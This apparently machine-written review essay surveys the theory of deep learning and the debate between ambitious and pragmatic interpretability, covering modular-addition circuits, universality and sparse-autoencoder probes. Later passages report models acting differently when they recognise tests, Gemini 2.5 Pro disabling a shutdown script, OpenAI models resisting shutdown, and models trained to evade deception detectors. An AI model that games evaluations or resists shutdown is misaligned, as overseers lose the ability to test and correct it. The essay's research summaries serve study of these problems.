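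*Quick paper review*, a critical response, is more confident that such a theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. It says most of the work so far explains facts that experimenters already knew. It counts rules for scaling hyperparameters as the main exception, but argues that engineers could have found these by experiment or with very simple models. A commenter replies that the theory is impressive, and that its limited relevance to the largest models suggests theorists should study the structure of data instead. Simon and colleagues think it is necessary to study both training and the structure of data. The random-label experiment shows that generalisation depends on the data, so a theory of training alone can't fully explain it.

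### Average cases and worst cases

Learning mechanics also differs from classical learning theory in what counts as a good result. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous guarantees for the worst case. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary, relates this preference to researchers' backgrounds. Many theorists of machine learning came from computer science, where research resembles mathematics and emphasises proof. Physicists more often accept a model that isn't fully rigorous if it explains real data. They also test a formula by checking extreme cases, such as whether it predicts that a very dense object falls as if there were no air.

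Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier shows why average-case results are attractive. Calculating typical scores correctly predicts that the classifier will misclassify about one new input in 30,000, whereas the uniform convergence bound is useless. The average-case calculation is also clearly the better explanation of why the classifier works.

But the bound is useless because the classifier really does always fail on some inputs, which anyone who knew the training data could construct. An average over ordinary inputs doesn't reveal these failures. *Quick paper review* makes a related objection, that learning mechanics offers no hope of finding the algorithm in any particular network or of auditing it rigorously. An engineer can use a theory of typical behaviour to choose a learning rate, but a company can't use it to rule out a dangerous action by one specific model. Simon and colleagues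 partly accept this division of labour. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and hope that a theory of training can clarify when the assumptions of interpretability hold, such as the assumption that features correspond to directions in the space of activations.

Average-case methods can still account for rare events, because they can average over networks instead of inputs. For instance, Wu and colleagues' estimates of rare outputs are accurate for typical random weights but aren't guaranteed to be accurate for every set of weights. Such an estimate wouldn't protect against someone who deliberately searches for an input that produces the rare output.

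## Whether an account of one network holds for others

Researchers who work out how one trained network functions usually hope to learn something about other networks too. *Zoom In* proposed that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar features and circuits, a hypothesis called universality. An account could be general in several ways. The same mechanism might appear whatever random weights training starts from, or in networks trained on different tasks. Mechanisms might also differ, but in a way that a single principle of training predicts. The most thorough tests involve small networks that learn modular addition, the clock arithmetic mentioned earlier.

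### Addition by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies small transformers trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The main network had one layer with 512 perceptron neurons and trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these pairs but began to get other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking.

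The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w is k/113 of a full turn for some whole number k, called the frequency. It stores the cosine and sine of the angle, and adds two angles with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

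For example, consider 10 + 5 = 3 on an ordinary clock with 12 hours. At frequency 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so the two angles are 300 and 150 degrees. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0 and a sine of (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. These belong to an angle of 90 degrees, or three hours. But the neighbouring answers, 2 and 4, score almost as well as 3. At frequency 5, each hour is 150 degrees, and those neighbours get low scores. Adding the two frequencies makes the right answer stand out:

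| Answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

On a clock with 113 hours, a single frequency would give the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998. The network combined five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

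Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies throughout the weights. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores are made up of cosines and sines at the five frequencies, apart from a remainder of less than 0.55 percent of their size. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with one frequency explains more than 85 percent of the variation in activity. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 percent.

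The ablations are consistent with this. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent, so the parts that the account leaves out had slightly hurt the network's performance.

Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could also follow its development. It formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the loss on new pairs hardly changed. The loss fell suddenly only when weight decay removed the memorised answers. The results were broadly similar for other random starting weights, depths and clock sizes, so the account seemed likely to be general.

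### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, soon found a different algorithm in very similar networks, which they trained on a clock with 59 hours. They named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock. It has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention heads can do because they multiply information by weights that depend on the input. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights so that both numbers always had equal weight, the network used another algorithm, which they named the Pizza.

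The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. In the example of 10 + 5, the points at 300 and 150 degrees have a midpoint in the direction of 225 degrees, which is half of 450. The pair 11 and 4 also adds up to 3, and its midpoint lies in exactly the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in. It can do this without multiplying, because

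|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

This doubles the angle t and gives the same result for opposite directions. Absolute values are easy for ordinary neurons, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). The resulting score for an answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle, because their midpoint gets closer to the centre. On the 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't distinguish them. It compensates by using several frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it answered 32.8 percent of pairs correctly. With three circles, it answered 91.4 percent correctly, and a Clock network with three circles answered all of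 them correctly.

To test the new account, the researchers compared both formulas with the scores of the network with fixed attention, for each circle separately. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75 percent. They then varied the attention weights gradually from fixed to fully learned. Networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as the share of learned attention increased, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

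Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers had. Some networks had arranged them along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain these networks. An account that is correct for one network can therefore be wrong for another that has learned the same task perfectly.

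### One algorithm or several

Later work suggests that the Clock and the Pizza are more alike than they first appeared. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined hundreds of networks and grouped neurons by frequency. A typical neuron in the first perceptron layer receives the input

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are shifts that the network has learned. If the two shifts are equal, the neuron's input depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, as in the Pizza. The shifts were nearly always close to equal, whether attention was fixed or learned. The researchers also re-examined a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation in a group of its neurons, and the inputs formed the same disc as in a Pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and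 colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network share a representation at one stage. But Zhong and colleagues had also measured the outputs, and found that the right answer's score depended mostly on the distance between the two numbers in their Pizza network, and much less on that distance in their Clock network. Whether these networks use one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description must include.

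In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a less detailed description that covers both. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The theorem doesn't help with clocks of 59 or 113 hours, because these numbers are prime, but networks can do something similar by narrowing down the answer with each frequency. In the table above, the three best answers at frequency 1 are 2, 3 and 4, and the three best at frequency 5 are 3, 8 and 10, so only 3 is in both groups.

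McCracken and colleagues prove that a network with n possible answers can separate the right one from the rest using a number of frequencies that grows only with the logarithm of n. According to their formula, if four frequencies are chosen at random on a clock with 113 hours, the probability is at least one half that the right answer will lead every other answer by more than 10 percent of the maximum score. Eight frequencies are enough for a clock with 100 times as many hours. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew as predicted for several architectures and for both prime and composite clock sizes.

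The abstract account applies to more networks because it includes less detail about each one. It leaves out how a network narrows down the answer, so on its own it can't be used to predict that a Pizza network with one circle fails on opposite numbers. It still leads to a prediction that could have turned out false, unlike the vague statement that all the networks use waves.

### From clocks to shuffles

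Clock addition is one example of a group, a set of operations in which doing two in a row always has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five objects form another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. The network represents each operation as a matrix, multiplies the matrices of the two operations it is given, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. For a clock the matrices are rotations, so the algorithm reduces to the Clock algorithm.

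Chughtai and colleagues tested universality by training networks with different architectures and random starting weights on several mathematical groups. A group has several basic sets of matrices, called irreducible representations, and each network used only some of them. Which ones it used, how many, and in what order it learned them varied with the starting weights. The researchers call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share principles but carry them out in somewhat arbitrary ways, and against strong universality, in which the same features and circuits would appear every time.

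Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with shuffles and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the network sorts shuffles into sets, called cosets, whose members share a property, such as moving the first object to the fifth place. One type of neuron assigns a number to each of the two input shuffles, and the numbers cancel exactly when the combined shuffle puts a particular object in a particular place. The 25 combinations of object and place together identify the shuffle.

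In more than 200 networks, the activity of nearly all the neurons depended on cosets. Stander and colleagues also replaced the function max(0, z) with the absolute value |z|. Under their account, this should make the neurons better at detecting whether the numbers cancel, and the loss did fall. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case in which the matrices are single numbers. Most of the original evidence fit both accounts, because neurons that respond to cosets also have weights concentrated on particular representations.

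Wu and colleagues re-examined this dispute with proofs and found structure that both teams had missed. Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm gives the right answer for every finite group, but that is not evidence that any network uses it. McCracken and colleagues think the coset account is the more promising basis for universality, since their own narrowing-down process uses approximate cosets. They conjecture that networks trained on any group will do something similar, but they haven't tested groups between the two extremes of clocks with a prime number of hours and the full set of shuffles.

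### Deriving the mechanism from training

Theorists have recently tried to explain why training produces waves. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, start from the statistics of the training data. These statistics have a symmetry, because moving every number on the clock forward by one hour leaves the pattern of sums intact. Data with this symmetry can naturally be broken down into waves, since shifting a wave doesn't change its frequency, and so each frequency develops almost independently of the others during training.

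If the data favour some frequencies, networks learn those first. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a network that adds numbers on a 20-hour clock, where the representation of each number contains three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves one at a time, starting with the strongest, much like the solvable linear networks described earlier.

In the more common set-up, the inputs favour no frequency, so the random starting weights determine which one each neuron learns. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied two-layer networks with 512 neurons, trained to add on a 23-hour clock. Each neuron's weights start as a random mixture of waves at all 11 frequencies. A wave grows faster the larger it is, and the more closely its positions in the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights match. Small advantages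 therefore compound until one frequency dominates the neuron. In principle, someone could predict each neuron's final frequency from the untrained weights.

The same theory explains how the neurons work together. Each neuron's contribution to the scores contains a signal, which is highest at the right answer, and two other terms that depend on the neuron. If neurons cover all the frequencies and their waves are evenly spread around the circle, most of the unwanted terms cancel. Up to a common factor, the score of an answer c to x + y is then

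−1 + p/2 if c = x + y, plus p/4 for each of 2x and 2y that equals c,

where p is the number of hours. For 3 + 5 on the 23-hour clock, the right answer, 8, gets 10.5, while 6 and 10, which are twice each input, get 4.75 and all the others get −1. The theory therefore predicts which wrong answers come closest.

A follow-up, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), extends part of this to every finite group. It proves that, with probability 1 over the random starting weights, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. This result is much more general than an analysis of any number of trained networks, but it doesn't settle the dispute over shuffles, because both sides already agreed that the weights concentrate on particular representations. They disagreed about what the network does with those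 representations.

The theorem also applies only to two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs and that are trained on every possible pair. Nanda and colleagues' transformer had attention heads and was trained on less than a third of the pairs. The theory doesn't explain why networks switch between the Pizza and the Clock as attention changes, since its networks have no attention. Another gap is why one-layer networks with fixed input codes use all the available frequencies, while networks that have more layers or learn how to represent their inputs use only a few. McCracken and colleagues found how to trigger this change but don't know why it happens.

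### Similar representations in large networks

Some networks trained on other tasks appear to use similar mechanisms. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures, and that does so by combining waves with the same trigonometric identities. *Alternating Gradient Flows* cites studies that found similar wave features in large language models doing arithmetic. But no one has identified a comparable algorithm for most of what large models do, so researchers usually compare these models by their representations as a whole.

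In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They reported that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even between language and vision models. If the hypothesis is right, an account of the features in one capable model would be a good guide to those in another.

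*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the result depends on how researchers measure similarity. Common measures can give higher scores to deeper or wider networks even if their representations are no more alike. Some, for instance, are based on how closely weighted sums of one network's neurons can match weighted sums of another's. If both networks have at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, a perfect match is almost always possible, even if the networks have nothing in common.

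To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues compared each score with the scores that shuffled data produce by chance. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared on measures that compare the overall shape of two representations. Networks still agreed to a significant extent about which inputs are close neighbours, even across different kinds of data, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. For example, two networks might agree that huskies are most similar to malamutes and wolves, but disagree about how dogs as a whole relate to cars.

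Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs they represent as close neighbours. If they are right, this would help researchers match features between models, but not learn how either model computes them. Clock and Pizza networks both place numbers on circles, so comparing the circles wouldn't reveal that their outputs behave differently.

### Biology and physics

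Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics, and they spell out the parallels with physics in detail. Gradients move a network through the space of possible weights as forces move objects through space, and training settles near a minimum of the loss much as a physical system settles near a minimum of energy. Scaling laws describe networks by their overall statistics, as physicists do for systems with many parts.

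The comparison with biology fits the history of research on modular addition, in which researchers first described mechanisms in individual networks, then found variants and argued about how to classify them. But living things share many mechanisms inherited from common ancestors. Networks that start from independent random weights have no common ancestor, so any similarity between them must come from the training recipe. Such similarity is closer to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar solutions to similar problems. Researchers can test the causes of similarity far more directly than biologists can, by training hundreds of networks and changing one part of the recipe at a time.

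Modular addition also shows that interpretability and learning mechanics overlap. He and colleagues present their theorem about groups as an example of learning mechanics, although it predicts what individual neurons will do, which is normally the subject of interpretability. Theorists knew which features to derive because Nanda and colleagues, among others, had already found them in trained weights. For many mechanisms, interpretability may therefore have to come first, and a theory of training may then show how widely they apply.

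The comparison with physics is less exact in other respects. Liu (2026) points out in *What's the difference* that physicists don't know whether the smallest known particles are fundamental, whereas researchers know every basic part of a network. In principle, small-scale mechanisms must therefore be able to explain large-scale behaviour, but Liu admits that he does not know how to find explanations that are also simple and useful.

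A common objection to work on small models is that its findings may not carry over to large ones. Liu distinguishes effects that strengthen as models get larger, effects that fade, and effects that turn into a different effect with the same cause. This argument doesn't require the Clock itself to appear in a large language model, since the same principle of training could produce a different mechanism there. Liu is betting that many effects will strengthen or change form, but would agree with the critics if all of them faded.

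## Whether understanding should come first

Liu's bet on small models assumes that learning how a network works is worthwhile even before anyone knows how the knowledge will be useful. Other researchers want evidence of usefulness much earlier. In interpretability, Simon and colleagues describe a recent split between an ambitious camp, which hopes for full explanations of networks, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions. The best-known move from the ambitious camp to the pragmatic one came in 2025, when a Google DeepMind team gave up on full reverse engineering.

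### Reasons to put understanding first

Simon and colleagues advise newcomers to value understanding over benchmark results. Engineers measure progress by benchmarks, but a scientist contributes by helping other people understand something. Scientists often feel pressure to add a small performance gain to a paper to make it look relevant. Simon and colleagues think adding one usually weakens the science and hardly affects what engineers do. But when a gain follows naturally from a theory, they consider it a powerful demonstration of what the theorists have understood.

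Liu (2025), in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, blames publication culture for the shortage of such work. A publishable paper needs either a strong performance gain or a compelling story, and a story is compelling only if the effect is very surprising, like grokking, or appears in many settings. Liu often throws away interesting observations because they meet neither standard. Larger networks have also let the field make progress without understanding them, and Liu calls this lack of understanding a "cognitive debt" that researchers will have to repay. Simon and colleagues add that conferences tend to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity.

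These are the impressions of experienced researchers, and neither work measures how often reviewers reject good science. Liu's paper on superposition and scaling laws was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading conference, so conferences sometimes reward explanatory work. But Liu reports spending an excessive amount of time packaging results as stories.

Liu's remedy is to openly publish partial results from models small enough to train on an ordinary computer. One researcher might post an odd observation, a second connect it to another effect, and a third work out a theory. In *Physics of AI* (2026), Liu counts a phenomenon as understood when predictions broadly match new experiments. Sometimes matching the trend is enough, but Liu's group went further with grokking and found that the delay before the network generalizes is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay,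 so doubling the weight decay should halve the delay.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025), who led the work on weight-sparse transformers described earlier, gives two reasons for trying to understand networks fully. The first is that some hypotheses are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. A model that behaves well in every test might be harmless or scheming (hiding its real aims). Gao compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, so that each experiment yields only a little information. A programmer who uses a debugger can see the program's whole state, and often discovers several wrong assumptions at once.

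The second reason is that future AI systems will probably differ from current ones. People who know why a safety method works can judge whether it will keep working, or at least notice before it fails, which people who found it by trial and error can't do. Understanding matters less for methods that only save computation, because their failures are easy to see, while a safety method could fail without anyone noticing. Engineers used batch normalisation successfully with a false explanation of why it worked, and if it had stopped working, they would have seen the loss rise.

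Understanding networks could also lead to discoveries about the world. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that networks have become better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but that the patterns they find often give people no biological insight. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes how the company's researchers could work out a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a network trained on genomes. Biologists already knew the tree, so this is evidence that the network contains biological knowledge, but not yet that people can learn new biology from it. Goodfire, whose business is interpretability, argues that it is too early to give up on interpretability, and guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on it full time in 2025.

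### The results that changed a team's course

Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition by rotation, also leads the Google DeepMind team. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would break any activation down into readable features. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. This measure improved, but in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalls learning little in the first half of 2024 about whether the technique was useful.

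The team then tried a practical task, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described in March 2025. They wanted to detect harmful requests from the activations h at one layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B. The simplest detector was a linear probe, which calculates

score = w · h + b,

where the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. Its rival used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers expected the rival to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. They trained both on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on different datasets with new jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to make a model comply with harmful requests.

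The researchers scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. Detectors based on a single feature couldn't fit the training data. Detectors based on about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap between single features and the linear probe.

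Part of the problem was that the autoencoder discarded useful information. A linear probe trained on its reconstruction of h scored only 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, it put about one pair of requests in 20 in the wrong order, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the original probe.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found the same pattern across 113 classification tasks. They imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on a validation set. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs) added to five standard methods, the practitioner would have chosen them for 14 tasks, but the average result on new data got slightly worse. SAEs also didn't help on average when training data were scarce or unbalanced. In *Takeaways From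 Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but promising results kept disappearing once they looked harder for a strong simple method.

Sparse autoencoders did help find flaws in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their two classes well, because all the questions were in the harmless set. They fixed this before comparing the detectors, and the fix probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an autoencoder, by looking at the texts that a linear probe responded to most strongly.

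It is hard to tell how much these results reveal about the larger goal of understanding networks fully. Smith and colleagues point out that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect sparse autoencoder could be outperformed. They also don't regard sparse autoencoders as reverse engineering, because the autoencoders are too inaccurate and describe representations instead of mechanisms. The experiments are therefore good evidence against investing heavily in sparse autoencoders, but only indirect evidence against pursuing full understanding.

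The team has other reasons for doubting that goal. Networks often compensate when researchers ablate a part, which makes it hard to tell what the part does. Current models also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so a single answer can depend on many runs of the network. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

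### Proxy tasks and limits on curiosity

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the team's new approach, in which a project starts from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when people test them. Researchers usually can't study this goal directly, so they choose a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards it. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

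The main example comes from Anthropic. In its alignment tests, which look for harmful behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 percent of the time. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared its activations on two kinds of prompt:

v = h("you're in a test") − h("you are talking to a real user").

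Subtracting v from the activations made the model less aware of being tested, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. A single pair of prompts was enough to find v, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers solved a practical problem without knowing how the model recognises a test. However, Google DeepMind warns that in such experiments it is hard to tell whether a change in behaviour is a side effect of the edit. A better account of what v represents would help settle this.

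The team's rule is to try the simplest methods first. For instance, it wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which showed confusion about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied, and they stopped there without examining any activations. This method depends on models writing down their reasoning, and other researchers later found that some OpenAI models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

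The team also has rules for research driven by curiosity:

- Start in a setting that resembles important features of future systems, such as a real model that has behaved deceptively.
- Set a time limit in advance. The team aims for two weeks, and recommends stopping every few days to ask what the main idea is.
- At the end, confirm the finding with a proxy task, which can be as simple as a correct prediction about an intervention. The result should concern the model's behaviour and not only its features.
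- If there is no such task, drop the project or extend it once, with a new time limit.

One project that met these conditions began with a study of why language models make up facts. The researchers came across features that seemed to indicate whether a model recognised a person or place. They showed that changing these features could make the model invent an answer, or respond that it didn't know an answer it could otherwise give. Nanda's earlier work on modular addition would have had more trouble meeting the conditions, because the team holds projects on toy models to a higher standard.

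The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected science may produce the most important breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. They think researchers already do more of it than its value justifies, because researchers find it the most appealing work.

Lindsey's team works differently. The Sonnet result began when its members wondered what would happen if the model thought it was talking to real users. In another project, they spent a month or two exploring what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is before they found a direction in the activations that represents it. A two-week limit might have ended that project. Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is much to discover. This is a reasonable defence of the limit as advice for most people, but it means that Google DeepMind's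 best example of pragmatic work didn't come from following its own rules.

### Doubts about mechanisms in complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott are more sceptical and doubt that a large network has mechanisms a person could grasp. In May 2025 they described AI models as complex systems, in which countless weak interactions produce behaviour that no part shows alone. People can't fully explain their own decisions either. A driver who chooses one of two equally good parking spaces may not be able to say why, because too many small influences contributed. Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago. This is close to Lillicrap and Kording's incompressibility argument.

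Their second argument is that the field has produced little. Sullivan had counted saliency maps among the tools that help modellers understand their networks, but in 2020 researchers found that some of these maps barely changed when parts of a network were replaced with random values, so they can't reveal much about what the network learned. Other researchers thought they had found the meaning of a neuron in the language model BERT, but with a different dataset it responded to different kinds of sentence. A study of one skill in Chinchilla took months, and the parts it identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to get fewer resources.

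Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying broad patterns of activity, which researchers have used to make models more honest and harder to attack. The vector that made Sonnet less aware of tests is one such pattern, so that result supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice as much as it supports Google DeepMind's.

Many of the failures came from labelling neurons or highlighting pixels without intervening on the network to test the explanation. The accounts of addition by rotation and of bracket counting passed such tests, but only in small networks and on narrow tasks, so they don't show that anyone could explain a large model in the same way. In reply to the general argument, Goodfire says that biologists have made great progress with complex systems by studying them at several levels, even though they can't measure or control those systems nearly as well as researchers can measure or control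 a network.

### The dispute over full understanding

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Gao published an essay arguing that ambitious research has objective tests too. One test replaces a feature's real activations with those that its written explanation predicts, and checks whether the network still works. Another checks whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. As evidence of progress, Gao notes that a circuit from 2022 included more than two dozen whole attention heads of 64 channels each, while recent circuits of similar ability use about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges, however, that researchers had trained the more recent network to be readable.

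A critic who commented on the essay asks what "full understanding" means. One person could not answer every question about a model from memory, because a model contains too much detail for anyone to hold. Looking up only the details relevant to a question would not make the answer certain, because ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes it wrong would still require all the detail. That leaves answers that are uncertain but much more reliable than pragmatic methods can give. The critic sees no reason to call this goal ambitious, and doubts that it is practical when networks compensate for damaged parts.

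The critic is right that certainty about a large model isn't possible yet, as the difficulty of writing useful proofs suggests. But the weaker goal differs somewhat from the pragmatic one. Someone with the weaker goal would keep trying to explain a small network completely even if nobody had a use for the explanation, while Google DeepMind would want a proxy task first. The critic still wants most of the ambitious projects to continue, partly because their results seem more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

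Another commenter defends ambitious work by arguing that pragmatic methods may stop working once people rely on them. If developers train a model until a deception detector no longer responds, the model may have learned to evade the detector rather than to be honest. Someone who understood what caused the deception could fix the cause itself. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that researchers will understand the cause in time.

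Commenters on Google DeepMind's post had a similar exchange. One, Richard, argued that planning for impact within ten years steers people away from important science, since Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would be used for. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these can substantially reduce the risks of AI. Examples like Newton are also chosen because they succeeded, so they don't show how often open-ended research fails.

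*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) raises a different objection, that a method can improve a metric without improving anyone's understanding of the model. It describes two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for practical results. Researchers who look inside a model but are judged only on results do the extra work of studying its internals, and their methods then lose to simpler ones. Over time, only the work that beats those simpler methods continues, whether or not it explains anything.

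Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, translate Claude's activations into ordinary text. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the text may describe structure that isn't there. A translation could therefore state that Claude suspects it is being tested when its activations contain no such suspicion.

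Google DeepMind had anticipated part of this objection and argued that proxy tasks can measure understanding. In one study it cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers had to find out what it was. But Google DeepMind concedes that some of the successful methods amounted to searching the training documents for suspicious passages. So researchers can solve even a task designed to test understanding without understanding the model. It is harder to correctly predict the effect of an edit by luck before making it. Google DeepMind accepts such predictions as a proxy task, and they would also satisfy Liu's criterion for understanding.

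### When AI systems do the research

A newer objection is that AI systems will understand neural networks before people do, so people needn't try. Simon and colleagues give three replies. First, theory is already useful and will have more effect in the near future. Second, they think AI is unlikely to solve the theory of deep learning on its own, and they expect breakthroughs from scientists who work with AI. Third, people will have to oversee AI systems unless they trust the systems to police themselves, and a theory that people can follow would help them do this.

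The 2026 work on mechanistic estimates is relevant to the second reply, since an OpenAI model disproved one of the conjectures and Claude wrote the code for a contest entry. People still chose the problems in both cases, as Simon and colleagues would expect. But the OpenAI model did the hardest part of its problem, and it is not clear why choosing problems should remain a human task. The first reply applies only to the period before AI takes over.

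The third reply is the strongest because it doesn't depend on people being better researchers than AI. It requires supervisors to understand an explanation well enough to check it, but not to discover it themselves. If an AI system explains why another model is safe, the supervisor can ask the system to predict what the model will do after a particular edit, and then run the experiment. The problems with natural language autoencoders show that fluent text alone isn't enough.

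Automation could also make ambitious research more practical. Explaining circuits by hand is slow even in weight-sparse networks, so explaining a large network this way would take far too many people. Google DeepMind reports that AI agents can already carry out some investigations, and Goodfire uses them in its research. A supporter of Gao's essay considers an approach promising if it could succeed with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour, even if its results look very limited now.

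The same labour could instead produce improvements that nobody understands, as already happened in the contest on mechanistic estimates. AI agents rewarded only for better scores would have little reason to look for explanations, so Liu's cognitive debt would grow faster. People who want to understand the results would have to make explanations part of the task.

### Changes of position and standards of failure

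Nanda reconstructed an algorithm in full in 2023 but abandoned that goal for large models in 2025, the clearest change of mind on either side. Kantamneni and colleagues also became much more negative about sparse autoencoders between their first results and their paper. The split persisted into 2026. Simon and colleagues described both camps in April, and the critique of pragmatic interpretability in May addressed the position Google DeepMind had announced the previous December.

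The two sides have always been closer than their names suggest. Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want it to stop. Gao agrees that a field needs good empirical feedback. They disagree mainly about what an additional researcher should work on and how to judge the results.

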